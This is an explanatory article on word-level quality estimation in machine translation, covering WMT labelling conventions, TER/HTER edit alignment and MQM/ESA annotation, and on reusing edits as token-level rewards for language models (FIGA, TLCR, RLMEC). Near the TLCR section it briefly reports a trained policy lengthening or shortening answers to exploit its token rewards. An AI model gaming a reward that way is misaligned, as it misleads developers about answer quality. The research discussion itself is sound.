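# Word-level quality estimation in machine translation and its lessons for token-level AI feedback

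## What is word-level quality estimation, and why compare it with AI feedback?

Word-level quality estimation is the task of predicting which words of a machine translation are wrong, without a correct translation to compare it with. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation) first made it one of its annual competitions in 2013. For many of the years since, the organisers got the correct labels by using a program to compare machine output with a person's correction of it and tag the words that differed. Several methods for training language models, the systems behind chatbots, now get their training signal in nearly the same way.

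A small example covers both uses. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, illustrate their competition with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano", which a system has rendered as "I don't speak Spanish!" The corrected version is "We don't speak Italian." If punctuation marks count as words, the comparison looks like this:

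| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | I | don't | speak | Spanish | ! |
| Edited version | We | don't | speak | Italian | . |
| Tag for a translator | BAD | OK | OK | BAD | BAD |
| Reward for a model | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The tags could be shown to a translator as coloured words on a screen, marking where to look. The rewards could be used to train the model that wrote the sentence, making "I", "Spanish" and the exclamation mark less likely in those positions next time. The size of the penalty is arbitrary here. Someone rewrote the sentence, and a program derived both rows of labels from the edits, so nobody had to judge individual words.

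### Translations and their editors

Machine translation is often worth correcting but not good enough to publish as it is, so translators edit it. Both the corrected text and the act of correcting are called a post-edit. Quality estimation supports this work. *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013) describes using it to decide which output should go to a human editor first and to choose among translations from several systems. Both decisions are made before a correct translation exists, so older evaluation methods that need one as a reference can't be used.

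The usual target for whole sentences is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. It is the number of edits needed to turn the output into its post-edited version, divided by the length of that version. The Italian example needs three edits and its post-edited version has five words, so its HTER is 0.6. In 2013 the organisers also asked for predictions of how many seconds a translator would need for each sentence, so that translation software could hide poor suggestions.

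Word-level estimation tries to show which words need editing, which an HTER of 0.6 does not. It tags a word OK if an editor would keep it and BAD if an editor would replace or delete it. Bojar and colleagues called these tags Keep and Change, and defined them by what a post-editor should do with the word. Those names describe an action, while OK and BAD sound like a judgment of the word itself. This can mislead when an editor makes a preferential edit, which is a change made for taste, because the word is tagged BAD even though it isn't an error.

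### Marking errors directly

Direct annotation is another way to find out which words are wrong. A translator reads the output beside its source and highlights each error span, the stretch of text that makes up one error, without rewriting anything.

The older of them, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of two European research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, turned it into a scoring scheme for general machine translation. Their annotators, all professional translators, worked through documents segment by segment (a segment is a sentence or a short passage) and recorded a span, a category and a severity for each error. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale. A major error is a true mistake of translation or grammar, a minor one is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral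 mark records a purely subjective opinion. Each mark then adds to the segment's penalty:

| Mark | Weight |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |
| Segment too garbled to annotate ("non-translation") | 25 |

Annotators mark up to five errors in a segment, choosing the most severe, so the penalty ranges from 0 to 25. Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 after testing values from 1 to 10, because it gave the best combination of stable system rankings and ability to distinguish between systems.

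Under this scheme, the Italian example would probably have two major errors, "I" and "Spanish", and one minor punctuation error, for a penalty of 10.1. The exclamation mark accounts for about one per cent of that penalty, but in the row of tags it is one of three BAD tags and counts as much as the wrong language. The neutral mark also lets annotators record their taste without adding to the penalty, while an editor with the same taste can only change the word or leave it alone.

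MQM is expensive because it requires trained experts. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) estimated that an MQM segment can cost up to about ten times as much as a simple rating of overall quality, and proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a compromise. An ESA annotator marks error spans as major or minor without categorizing them, uses a special tag for omissions, and then gives the segment an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English–German translations from 12 systems and one human, which form 78 possible pairs to rank. ESA ordered 94.9% of these pairs the same way as an earlier expert MQM campaign, and so did a new round of MQM.

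That result concerns the ranking of systems, which averages over many marks. The individual marks varied a good deal between annotators. Annotators in the earlier MQM campaign marked 3.37 error spans per segment, while the new MQM annotators marked 0.53 on the same translations. Direct annotation avoids some problems of edit-derived labels, but the labels still depend on who makes them.

A newer variant shows the annotator several translations of the same text at once, on the theory that noticing an error in one helps the annotator find errors in the others. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this on English–Japanese translation in *Contrastive ESA*. When annotators saw three translations at once, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. The variant also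 ties scores to written descriptions. For example, a score of 85 or above means that the translation conveys the full meaning and needs little or no proofreading.

### Who made the labels, 2013 to 2026

WMT has used both kinds of label, without moving steadily from one to the other. In the first three years, the labels came from three different types of people.

The 2013 labels came from a field trial of CASMACAT, a computer-assisted translation tool. Translators post-edited Spanish machine translations of 22 English news articles, with at least two of the five translators working on each of 15 documents. Bojar and colleagues derived the Keep and Change labels by comparing each output with its post-edit. For the 2014 labels, professional translators marked errors by hand instead of editing, using the core MQM categories on translations that needed only a little repair, according to the task's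 announcement, WMT's *Shared Task* (2014). In 2015 the organisers returned to edits, this time from a crowdsourced workforce. WMT's *Shared Task* (2015) describes a much larger set, with 11,271 English–Spanish sentences for training alone and labels that a program computed from the post-edits. These labels were called GOOD and BAD. Words of judgement suited the hand-marked errors of 2014, and they stayed in use when the labels again recorded what editors had done.

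WMT switched to professional post-editors in 2016. Its *Shared Task* that year provided 15,000 English–German segments from information technology, and the 2017 *Shared Task* added pharmaceutical texts.

Earlier tags could not mark a missing word, because each tag was attached to a word in the translation. WMT's *Shared Task* for 2018 therefore introduced gap tags, which cover the spaces between words and at either end of the sentence. A gap is tagged BAD if the editor inserted something there, so a sentence of five words now had eleven tags. The organisers also began to tag the source sentence, to show which of its words had led to the errors. The same edition added output from neural systems, which have since replaced the older statistical ones. For some language pairs, about half of the neural translations in the collected data needed no editing, and the organisers removed most of these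 so that enough errors remained to learn from. In WMT's *Shared Task* (2019), all the data came from neural systems, but the stated aim of the word-level task was still to help with post-editing.

In 2022 the word-level task returned to direct annotation for some language pairs. *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva et al., 2022) reports MQM labels for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English, and post-edit labels for the other main language pairs. The organisers adopted MQM out of concern that post-edits can obscure where an error lies and how much it matters. They reduced both kinds of label to OK and BAD. Any word inside an MQM error span became BAD, whatever the severity, so a misplaced comma and a reversed meaning again got the same label. They also dropped gap tags and marked an omission on the next word. WMT presented MQM as new to the quality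 estimation task that year, but the task had used hand-made labels in 2014, and a separate document-level competition had used MQM annotations since 2018.

By 2024, WMT was asking for error spans with a severity instead of binary OK and BAD tags. In 2025, the organisers merged quality estimation with the evaluation metrics competition. Lavie and colleagues used ESA annotations for 14 of the 16 language pairs in the merged task and MQM for the other two.

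The 2026 edition took its correct answers from contrastive ESA. WMT (2026) set three main tasks: finding error spans, predicting the overall score, and identifying error-free segments. The last task is new and closer to a business decision than a diagnosis, since it aims to find translations that can be released without human review. WMT (2026) counts a segment as error-free if its annotator marked no error spans and gave it a score of at least 85. Post-editing still supplied some of the reference translations in 2026, but no longer the error labels.

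### From one score to a score for every token

While WMT was moving away from edit-derived labels, language model developers were starting to use them for a different purpose. Understanding why requires a rough idea of how these models learn from feedback.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Developers collect human preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The policy then writes answers, the reward model gives each answer one score, and training raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored well and lowers it for those in answers that scored badly.

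In the standard arrangement the number arrives only once. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) writes the rewards for an answer of *n* tokens as

[−KL₁, −KL₂, …, R − KLₙ].

The KL terms are small penalties that keep the policy close to the model it started from. R is the score for the whole answer, given at the last token. Suppose a 200-token answer gets a low score because one token, a date, is wrong. The other 199 tokens are correct, but R doesn't distinguish them from the date. Working out which tokens were responsible for the reward is called the credit assignment problem. Existing algorithms estimate each token's share, and over very many answers the effects on the correct tokens should roughly cancel out, but the estimates are noisy and the process wastes data.

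A dense reward addresses the problem directly by giving each token or span its own number, so the list becomes [R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ]. This helps only as far as the numbers are right, because a wrong token-level reward penalizes a specific word that was correct, while a single score for the whole answer leaves the location of the error unclear.

Edits are a convenient source of those numbers. In *TLCR* (2024), a separate language model revises an answer that people had rejected, and the tokens that differ between the two versions become the labels for training a token-level reward model. *Beyond Imitation* (2023) applies the comparison more directly, penalising tokens that the revision deleted or replaced, rewarding those it introduced, and largely ignoring the rest. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (2024) uses the same kind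 of comparison to find the revised tokens in a model's solution and give them extra weight.

All of these methods find the changes with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. WMT's labelling program allowed the same operations. It could also treat a moved phrase as a single edit, but the organisers switched that option off for the word labels from 2015, which makes the two ways of calculating edits closely similar.

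"Dense" also has a looser use, which can mislead. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses the term for a reward of max(0, 1 − D/n), where D is the Levenshtein distance in characters between the output and a target text, and n is the length of the longer one. If the output and target are both ten characters long and differ in two characters, the reward is 0.8. This resembles HTER, except that higher is better. It is a graded score for the whole output and doesn't identify which characters are wrong.

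Since 2013, translation researchers have made labels from edits, trained systems on them and checked them against human judgement. They have found noise, biased editors, edits larger than the error required, and evaluations that scored the wrong systems too highly. Developers who make token-level rewards in the same way may meet some of these faults, but not necessarily all of them, because the two settings differ. A translation has a source text that settles most of what it should mean, but an answer to an open question usually has no equivalent. WMT's editors were people, while the editor in *TLCR* is a language model. These differences may make some of the faults worse and others rare.

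## How does an edited sentence become OK and BAD tags?

The program that produces the tags receives only the machine translation and its post-edit, with no record of the editing. An editor may have fixed a single word, moved a phrase or retyped the whole line, and all three can produce the same pair of texts. The program therefore looks for the smallest number of edits that would turn the translation into the post-edit, and tags the words as if the editor had made exactly those edits. WMT used TERCOM, which calculates the translation edit rate (TER), a measure that Snover, Dorr and colleagues defined in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (2006).

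Suppose a system writes "he put the keys in the table yesterday evening", and an editor changes it to "yesterday evening he put the keys on the table". The only mistake is "in". The editor moved the time phrase as a matter of taste.

### Finding the cheapest edits

Tokenisation first splits each text into the units to compare, mostly words and punctuation marks. Under WMT's settings, two units match only if they are identical, so "key" and "keys" are treated as completely different words.

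Next comes the search for the cheapest edits. The program may insert a word, delete one or substitute one for another, and each of these costs 1. Keeping a word is free. There are 1,462,563 ways to work through two nine-word sentences with these operations, so trying them all is wasteful. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving the problem for short beginnings of the two texts first and building on the results. Let D(i, j) be the fewest edits that turn the first i words of the output into the first j words of the post-edit. It is the smallest of three numbers:

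- D(i−1, j) + 1, if the last step deletes output word i;
- D(i, j−1) + 1, if the last step inserts post-edit word j;
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, if the last step pairs the two words, where c is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ.

Here is the full calculation for the output "very very good" and the post-edit "very good". Each row adds a word of the output and each column a word of the post-edit.

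| | (nothing) | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| very | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| very | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| good | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right cell shows that one edit is needed. To find which edit, the program traces a path from that cell back to the top left, moving at each step to a cell that could have produced the current value.

For the sentence about the keys, the same procedure finds five edits:

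| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | – | – | he | put | the | keys | in | the | table | yesterday | evening |
| Post-edit | yesterday | evening | he | put | the | keys | on | the | table | – | – |
| Edit | insert | insert | | | | | substitute | | | delete | delete |
| Word tag | | | OK | OK | OK | OK | BAD | OK | OK | BAD | BAD |

The word tags follow directly from the edits. The inserted words are not in the output, so the gap tags account for them. Both belong in the gap before "he", which gets a single BAD tag because one tag covers any number of missing words. A sentence of N words has N + 1 gaps and so 2N + 1 tags, which makes 19 here. The four tags on "in", "yesterday", "evening" and the opening gap are BAD, but only the one on "in" marks a mistake.

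The error terms in the WMT reports can confuse readers. In *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2018), an insertion error is an extra word that the system inserted and the editor has to delete, and a deletion error is a word that the system left out.

### From TER to HTER

TER came first, as a way of scoring a machine translation against one or more independent human translations, called references:

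TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the references.

If there are several references, the program counts the edits needed to match the closest one. But a good translation can differ from all of them. In an example from Snover and colleagues, the output begins "this week the Saudis denied", while the reference begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week". The output is fluent but lacks the adjective "American", which appears in the reference. It needs four edits against 13 reference words, which gives a score of 31 per cent.

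In HTER, a person edits the output until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the program counts the edits between the output and that version instead of an independent reference. Snover and colleagues tried this on 100 Arabic sentences, each translated into English by two systems. Four native English speakers, coached to keep edits few, did the editing from existing English translations rather than the Arabic. The average edit rate fell from 49.6 per cent with four independent references to 33.5 per cent with the edited one. Substitutions accounted for most of the fall, presumably because editors accepted synonyms that the references did not contain. A second group then checked the edited versions and changed another 0.63 words per sentence, which raised the scores a little, because the first editors had been too lenient.

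The original HTER still divided the number of edits by the average length of the independent references, because Snover and colleagues worried that "crafty annotators" might otherwise lower the score by writing long versions, for instance by replacing a superfluous word instead of deleting it. WMT compares each output only with its post-edit and, as in the Italian example, divides by the post-edit's length.

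HTER can exceed 1. If an editor cuts a nine-word output down to three of its words, dividing the six edits by the three remaining words gives an HTER of 2. WMT has capped the score at 1 since at least 2015, although the 2016 training data included some higher values, which WMT advised participants to cap. After capping, a sentence that mostly needed cutting gets the same score as one that needed a complete rewrite.

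HTER measures the amount of editing, which is a poor guide to how serious the errors were. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset in which translators rated and edited the same sentences. In one Chinese translation, a man in a cage rubs a rusted pub instead of rusted bars. The fix was small and HTER was only 0.33, but the raters gave the sentence 33 out of 100. Another Chinese translation was literal but accurate, and the editor reworked it to make it more fluent, so its HTER was 1.00 even though the raters gave it 73.

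### Why WMT switched off block moves

TER has a fourth kind of edit, the shift, which moves a run of consecutive words to another place in the sentence. A shift counts as one edit however many words move and however far, a choice that Snover and colleagues themselves called somewhat arbitrary. With shifts, the keys sentence needs two edits, one to move "yesterday evening" to the front and one to replace "in". HTER is then 2/9, or 0.22, compared with 5/9, or 0.56, without shifts.

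Shifts also make the search much harder, because finding the fewest edits when blocks can move is an NP-complete problem. No known method is both fast and certain to find the best answer in every case. TERCOM therefore uses a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the move that most reduces the number of other edits still needed, until no move helps. It considers a move only if the moved words exactly match the post-edit at their destination, and only if both their original position and their destination were mismatched before. Dynamic programming then counts the remaining edits.

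The program accepts a move that saves just one other edit, although the move itself counts as an edit and the total stays the same. Snover and colleagues kept this rule because the resulting alignments looked more correct to them and often led to a slightly lower edit count later.

WMT used shifts for the sentence scores but switched them off for the word tags. The organisers did this by setting the maximum distance of a move to zero; the default is 50 words, according to the program's documentation, *Translation Error Rate (TER) 0.10.0*. WMT said in 2015, and again in later years, that recording moves as deletions and insertions would "avoid introducing noise in the annotation". It did not describe the noise, but the search for shifts may have been one source, because a greedy choice can be wrong and a move that saves nothing rests on the researchers' impression of what looks right. There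 is also no obvious tag for a correct word in the wrong place when the only choices are OK and BAD. Specia and colleagues added a third label for that case in a separate 2018 task, where a translator labelled phrases by hand.

Switching moves off makes the count exact, but it handles reordered text poorly. If an editor swaps two neighbouring blocks of different lengths with no words in common, the cheapest edits delete the shorter block and insert it again on the other side. Every word in that block becomes BAD, along with one gap. Because the choice depends on length, the program may tag a block the editor didn't move. If the time phrase in the example had been ten words long, the program would have kept it and marked all seven words about the keys as BAD, even though the editor had made the same change.

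Because word tags and sentence scores are computed with different settings, they can be inconsistent for the same post-edit. Fonseca, Yankovskaya and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Tasks on Quality Estimation*, confirm that shifts were on for HTER and off for the tags that year, so in the keys example HTER is 2/9 while the tags reflect five edits. Two years earlier, WMT had suggested that the share of BAD words in a sentence should be about the same as its HTER, and had also scored word-level systems on that basis. In the example that share is 3/9, which doesn't match HTER with or without shifts, because it leaves out the inserted words and counts the moved phrase twice.

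Capital letters caused a less deliberate mismatch between the word tags and HTER. Under the 2018 instructions, both were supposed to ignore case. Fonseca and colleagues report that the word tags were case-sensitive in 2018 and 2019 while HTER was not, and that they noticed only after releasing the 2019 training data. An editor who only capitalised a word could therefore produce a BAD tag in a sentence with an HTER of zero.

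### When two answers are equally cheap

The smallest set of edits is not always unique. In the small table for "very very good", the cell in the second "very" row and the "very" column has the value 1, and two routes lead to it. Deleting the second "very" gives the tags OK, BAD, OK, while deleting the first gives BAD, OK, OK. Nothing in the two texts favours either answer, so the program has to pick one. The order in which its code compares the options usually determines which "very" is tagged BAD.

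A translator looking at a highlighted "very" would see the problem either way. Word order is less forgiving. Suppose the output is "a car red" and the editor changes it to "a red car". Without shifts there are three ways to do this in two edits:

| Edits | a | car | red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace both words | OK | BAD | BAD |
| Delete "car" and insert it after "red" | OK | BAD | OK |
| Insert "red" before "car" and delete the later "red" | OK | OK | BAD |

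The noun, the adjective or both can be tagged BAD, depending on a detail of the software. With shifts on, the reordering would count as a single edit, but the program would still have to choose which word had moved.

Ties also affect gap tags. If an editor changes "a big house" to "a very large house", the shortest solution is one substitution and one insertion. The program can replace "big" with "large" and insert "very" before it, which is how most people would describe the change. With the same number of edits, it can replace "big" with "very" and insert "large" after it. "Big" is BAD in both cases, but the BAD gap is before it in the first and after it in the second. A fixed rule at least makes the choice consistent. Methods that turn Levenshtein edits into rewards face the same ties, and the rule then determines which token a model learns to avoid.

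### Conventions that changed

The tags for a given pair of texts also depend on the year. In the first word-level task, WMT (2013) offered a two-label version and a three-label version, which separated words to delete from words to substitute. By 2015 only the two-label version remained.

In 2022, the organisers replaced gap tags with a BAD tag on the word after an omission. They also added a token at the end of each sentence to take the tag when the last words were missing. Edit-derived labels and MQM marks could then share one format. The table applies each format to the keys example, assuming shifts stay off.

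| Format | Number of tags | BAD tags |
|---|---|---|
| Words only (2015–2017) | 9 | in, yesterday, evening |
| Words and gaps (from 2018) | 19 | in, yesterday, evening, the gap before "he" |
| Words and an end token (2022) | 10 | he, in, yesterday, evening |

In the 2022 format, "he" is tagged BAD even though it is correct and the editor kept it. The tag applies to the space beside "he", but a user who sees only the tags can't tell whether the pronoun itself is wrong.

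The change affected the MQM data too. According to WMT, the 2022 training sets for English–German and Chinese–English had no information about which words were missing, so they contained no BAD tags for omissions. The test sets did contain such tags, so a system trained only on those training sets would have learned to tag omissions as OK and scored lower on the test sets as a result.

These choices also change how common errors appear to be. In the keys example, 33 per cent of the tags are BAD in the first format, 21 per cent in the second and 40 per cent in the third. Published figures also depend on the format. Specia, Logacheva and Scarton (2016), in *5th Quality Estimation Shared Task*, report that 21.4 per cent of the words in their English–German training data are BAD, while Fonseca and colleagues give 7.06 per cent for theirs. The second dataset came from a neural system, but it also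 differs in format, since about half of its tags belong to gaps, most of which are OK.

Tagging the source sentence takes an extra step, in which a program links source words to the corresponding words in the other language. In 2018, the organisers linked the source to the post-edit and tagged a source word BAD if it was linked to a word the editor had inserted or substituted. Fomicheva and colleagues linked the source to the machine output instead, and tagged a source word BAD if it had no linked word there or if the editor had not kept the linked word. Both methods rely on automatic word alignment, which makes its own mistakes.

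They also tag source words BAD when the editor only moved their translations. Suppose the keys sentence came from the Spanish "Ayer por la noche puso las llaves en la mesa". A BAD tag on "en" is useful, since the word can mean "in" or "on" and probably caused the error. But if the program links "ayer" to "yesterday" and "noche" to "evening", both methods mark those words BAD as well, even though the system translated them correctly.

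### Can someone else reproduce the tags?

Tagging involves so many settings that a second team might not arrive at the same tags. Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *INDICQE-APE* while combining several years of WMT data, mostly for Indian languages, into one benchmark. They had 40,685 segments with a post-edit but no usable word tags, and wanted to generate the tags by WMT's rule. To check their version of the rule, they first applied it to 33,119 segments that already had tags and compared the new tags with the existing ones.

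The two sets of tags matched on 98.3 per cent of the 633,988 tokens and differed on roughly 11,000. Their Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.963. MCC measures agreement between two sets of binary labels, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, and it remains meaningful when one label is rarer than the other.

Tokenisation mattered a great deal, because tags can line up only if the words do. A tokeniser designed for Indian languages reproduced the original division into words exactly in 96 per cent of segments. Moses, the standard choice in WMT's recipe, did so in 66 per cent of segments overall and 31 per cent for Malayalam.

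Agreement also varied by language, from an MCC of about 0.97 for translations into English down to 0.929 for Marathi and 0.898 for Malayalam. Kanojia and colleagues connect this with word structure. Malayalam puts into one word what English spreads over several, so a single wrong ending makes the whole word BAD. This is a good reason to think Malayalam tags are cruder, but it doesn't explain why applying one rule twice to the same words should give different tags. Tokenisation can't be the cause either, because the specialised tokeniser matched the Malayalam data perfectly. Different settings for shifts or a different way of breaking ties could produce such a gap, and both would matter more in a language with flexible word order.

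Even so, anyone with the two texts and the right tokeniser can reproduce nearly all of the tags. Kanojia and colleagues say that their figures validate only how the tags are derived. Both sets of tags come from the same post-edits, so an unnecessary edit produces the same BAD tag in each and counts as agreement. Two teams could tag the keys sentence independently, agree on all 19 tags, and both be wrong about "yesterday evening".

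## How are edits turned into rewards for language models?

A wrong BAD tag on "yesterday evening" distracts a translator for a moment, but the same tag used as a reward trains a language model to stop putting time phrases at the end of a sentence. The methods that use edits as rewards date from late 2023 and 2024, and most begin with a minimal revision of a faulty answer, usually by a stronger language model. They differ in how they use the changed tokens in training, and their results conflict on how much the token-level part adds.

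### Fixed weights

The simplest method is FIGA, from *Beyond Imitation*. It has no reward model for tokens and no reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 revised answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, with a good reference answer in view. The resulting dataset has 17,333 pairs, all on questions where Alpaca had done badly. FIGA then trains on both versions of each answer with the loss

loss = −α · Σ log p(new token) + β · Σ log p(removed token).

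Replaced tokens count as removed, and their replacements as new. Training lowers the loss, which makes the new tokens more likely and the removed ones less likely. The researchers set α to 1 and β to 0.5, and gave kept tokens a weight of zero. In the sentence about the keys, "on" would get a weight of 1 and "in" a penalty of 0.5. FIGA would also reward "yesterday evening" at the start of the sentence and penalise it at the end.

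FIGA averaged 34.9 over seven benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 31.1, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, reached 33.1 with nearly five times as many examples.

That result depends on a filter. FIGA penalises a removed token only if the model gave it a probability above about 0.55. With no penalties, the average was 34.2, and the filtered penalties raised it by 0.7 points. Penalising every removed token, which corresponds to WMT's BAD tags, lowered it by about six points to 28.1, below the 31.7 that Alpaca scored before this training.

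This doesn't prove that the tags were wrong, because training of this kind can damage a model even with perfect labels. The penalty term has no lower bound, since log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, and it pushes a token's probability down hardest when the token is already unlikely.

*Beyond Imitation* also compares edits with direct annotation in a small test. The researchers asked ChatGPT which tokens of the revised answer affected its quality, and rewarded those instead. Without penalties, the edit-derived labels gave an average of 34.2, while two versions of ChatGPT's ratings gave 31.4 and 31.6. Rewarding every word not in the original answer gave 32.7. The results favour edits, but the direct annotations all came from a 2023 model.

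### A model that predicts the edits

FIGA can learn only from answers that already have a revision. *TLCR* instead trains a second model to predict the labels, and that model can then score any new answer the policy writes.

Its raw material is a public dataset of conversations in which people chose one of two answers. GPT-4 receives the prompt and both answers, works out why people preferred the chosen one, and minimally revises the rejected one. Tokens that it deletes or replaces get a negative label, tokens that it adds or substitutes get a positive one, and the rest are neutral. A discriminator, D, then reads each text from left to right and estimates the probability that the current token is positive. Its training loss for one token is

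loss = −p · log D − (1 − p) · log(1 − D),

where the target p is 1 for a positive token, 0 for a negative one and 0.5 for a neutral one. During reinforcement learning, the token's reward is 2D − 1, which runs from −1 to 1.

The loss is smallest when D equals the average target for that token in that context. The reward, 2D − 1, is then the share of positive labels minus the share of negative ones. For example, if GPT-4 would add a certain token in 30 per cent of similar cases, remove it in 10 per cent and leave it alone in the rest, the average target is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the reward is 0.2.

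The size of the reward therefore reflects how predictable an edit is rather than how much the error matters. A spelling that GPT-4 always changes can get a penalty close to −1, while a serious factual error that the discriminator doesn't detect gets about 0. A token that GPT-4 adds as often as it removes also gets 0, the same as a token it never changes. The discriminator uses only the text so far, so unlike a WMT system, which uses the whole translation, it cannot penalise a word for clashing with something later in the sentence.

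The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on these rewards and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. The scores are averages of three runs:

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| TLCR, rewards anywhere from −1 to 1 | 5.04 |
| TLCR, rewards rounded to −1, 0 or 1 | 4.89 |
| PPO, one reward per answer, original human preferences | 4.68 |
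| FIGA | 4.35 |
| PPO, one reward per answer, GPT-4's revisions | 4.21 |
| Fine-tuning only | 3.90 |

The 4.21 is the most informative of these scores. That model learned from the same GPT-4 revisions as TLCR, but its reward model gave each answer a single score, and it did worse than the model trained on the original human choices. In this experiment, the edits helped only after the researchers broke them down into token labels. Human annotators also put TLCR first. Five of them compared answers from four of these systems on 100 prompts and picked TLCR's as the best 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

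The discriminator predicted 81.4 per cent of held-out labels correctly. *TLCR* presents this as evidence of alignment with human preference, but the labels came from GPT-4's edits, so the figure measures agreement with GPT-4.

In a further experiment, when the researchers removed the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer answers, which gained more reward because they had more positive tokens. Its answers became shorter when only the negative rewards remained, since fewer tokens meant fewer penalties. Quality estimation doesn't have this problem because a translation's length is fixed before its words are tagged, while a policy's score depends partly on how many tokens it writes.

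### Rewards without token labels

Xu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, train a token-level reward model indirectly. They have Claude 2 edit the answer that people liked less, without seeing the one they preferred. They then train the reward model only to give the edited version a higher overall score than the original.

The score of an answer with T tokens is the average of its token rewards:

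R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for preferences, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the edited version wins, σ(R_edited − R_original), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so training widens the difference. Splitting the tokens into kept, new and removed ones gives

R_edited − R_original = [Σ kept / T_edited − Σ kept / T_original] + Σ new / T_edited − Σ removed / T_original.

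Here each Σ is a sum of token rewards, and a kept token can have a different reward in each text. Xu and colleagues want the loss to act only on the changed tokens, raising the rewards of the new ones and lowering those of the removed ones. This happens if the square bracket is zero, which is guaranteed only if every kept token gets the same reward in both texts and the texts are equally long. Xu and colleagues assume both conditions as an approximation and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that the method allocates rewards correctly.

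Neither condition usually holds in full. For example, suppose "he put the keys in the table" is corrected to "he put the keys on the table". The lengths match, and the scores for "he put the keys" cancel exactly, because the reward model reads from left to right and its input up to that point is the same in both versions. But "the table" follows "in" in one version and "on" in the other, so the reward model can lower its loss by scoring those two words differently, even though the editor didn't change them.

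An edit that changes an answer's length affects the reward of every kept token. Suppose an editor replaces one token of a ten-token answer with three, making it twelve tokens long. Each kept token then enters the difference with a weight of 1/12 − 1/10, or −1/60, so training pushes its reward down. This push is a sixth as strong as the one on the removed token, but there are nine kept tokens, so their combined push is larger. If the edit shortens the answer, training pushes the kept tokens' rewards up instead. Only relative rewards matter here, so an edit that adds detail lowers the rewards of the kept words relative to the added ones.

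Since the loss uses only averages, it can be computed without identifying which tokens changed. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) applies the same loss to ordinary pairs of winning and losing answers, without editing. Editing produces pairs of texts that differ in fewer places, so the reward model has fewer tokens that could explain why one text is worse.

Xu and colleagues compared their models with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, and counted how often a judge preferred each model's answer:

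| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Edited pairs, token-level rewards | 51.6 ± 1.8 |
| Edited pairs, one reward per answer | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
| Original pairs, one reward per answer | 46.5 ± 1.8 |

Replacing the original pairs with edited ones accounted for 4.7 points of the total 5.1-point gain. The token-level reward added the other 0.4, well within the margin of error. The 4.7 figure is also somewhat uncertain, because Xu and colleagues took the baseline's result from an earlier paper instead of training that model themselves. Token-level rewards may also speed up training. The full method reached its best performance after two hours of reinforcement learning, compared with four for the baseline, but the two differed in both data and reward, so the reward may not explain the difference.

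### A rewriter's probabilities as rewards

In mathematics and other reasoning tasks, a single wrong step can spoil an otherwise sound solution. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* introduces a method called RLMEC to address this. Claude 2 receives a question, the correct solution and a wrong attempt. It finds the first mistaken step and rewrites the attempt from there with as few changes as possible. A smaller model learns to do the same from these examples.

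That smaller model then serves as the reward model. As it goes through a new solution, it assigns a probability to each token, given everything before it. A rewriter that has learned to change little should give a high probability to any token it would copy and a low one to any token it would replace. The reward is this probability minus 0.5, cut off at limits that depend on whether the solution as a whole was right:

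| Rewriter's probability | Reward in a wrong solution | Reward in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −0.10 | 0 |

The rewriter's wording preferences can do direct harm only in wrong solutions, because no token in a correct solution can lose reward. If the rewriter finds three phrasings equally likely at some point in a wrong solution, each may get a probability below 0.5 and a small penalty.

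In *Levenshtein Training for Word-level Quality Estimation*, Ding, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues (2021) had already tagged words as OK or BAD with a translation model that works by repeatedly editing its own output. The model learned to post-edit first and label afterwards, much as RLMEC's reward model learns to rewrite before it scores.

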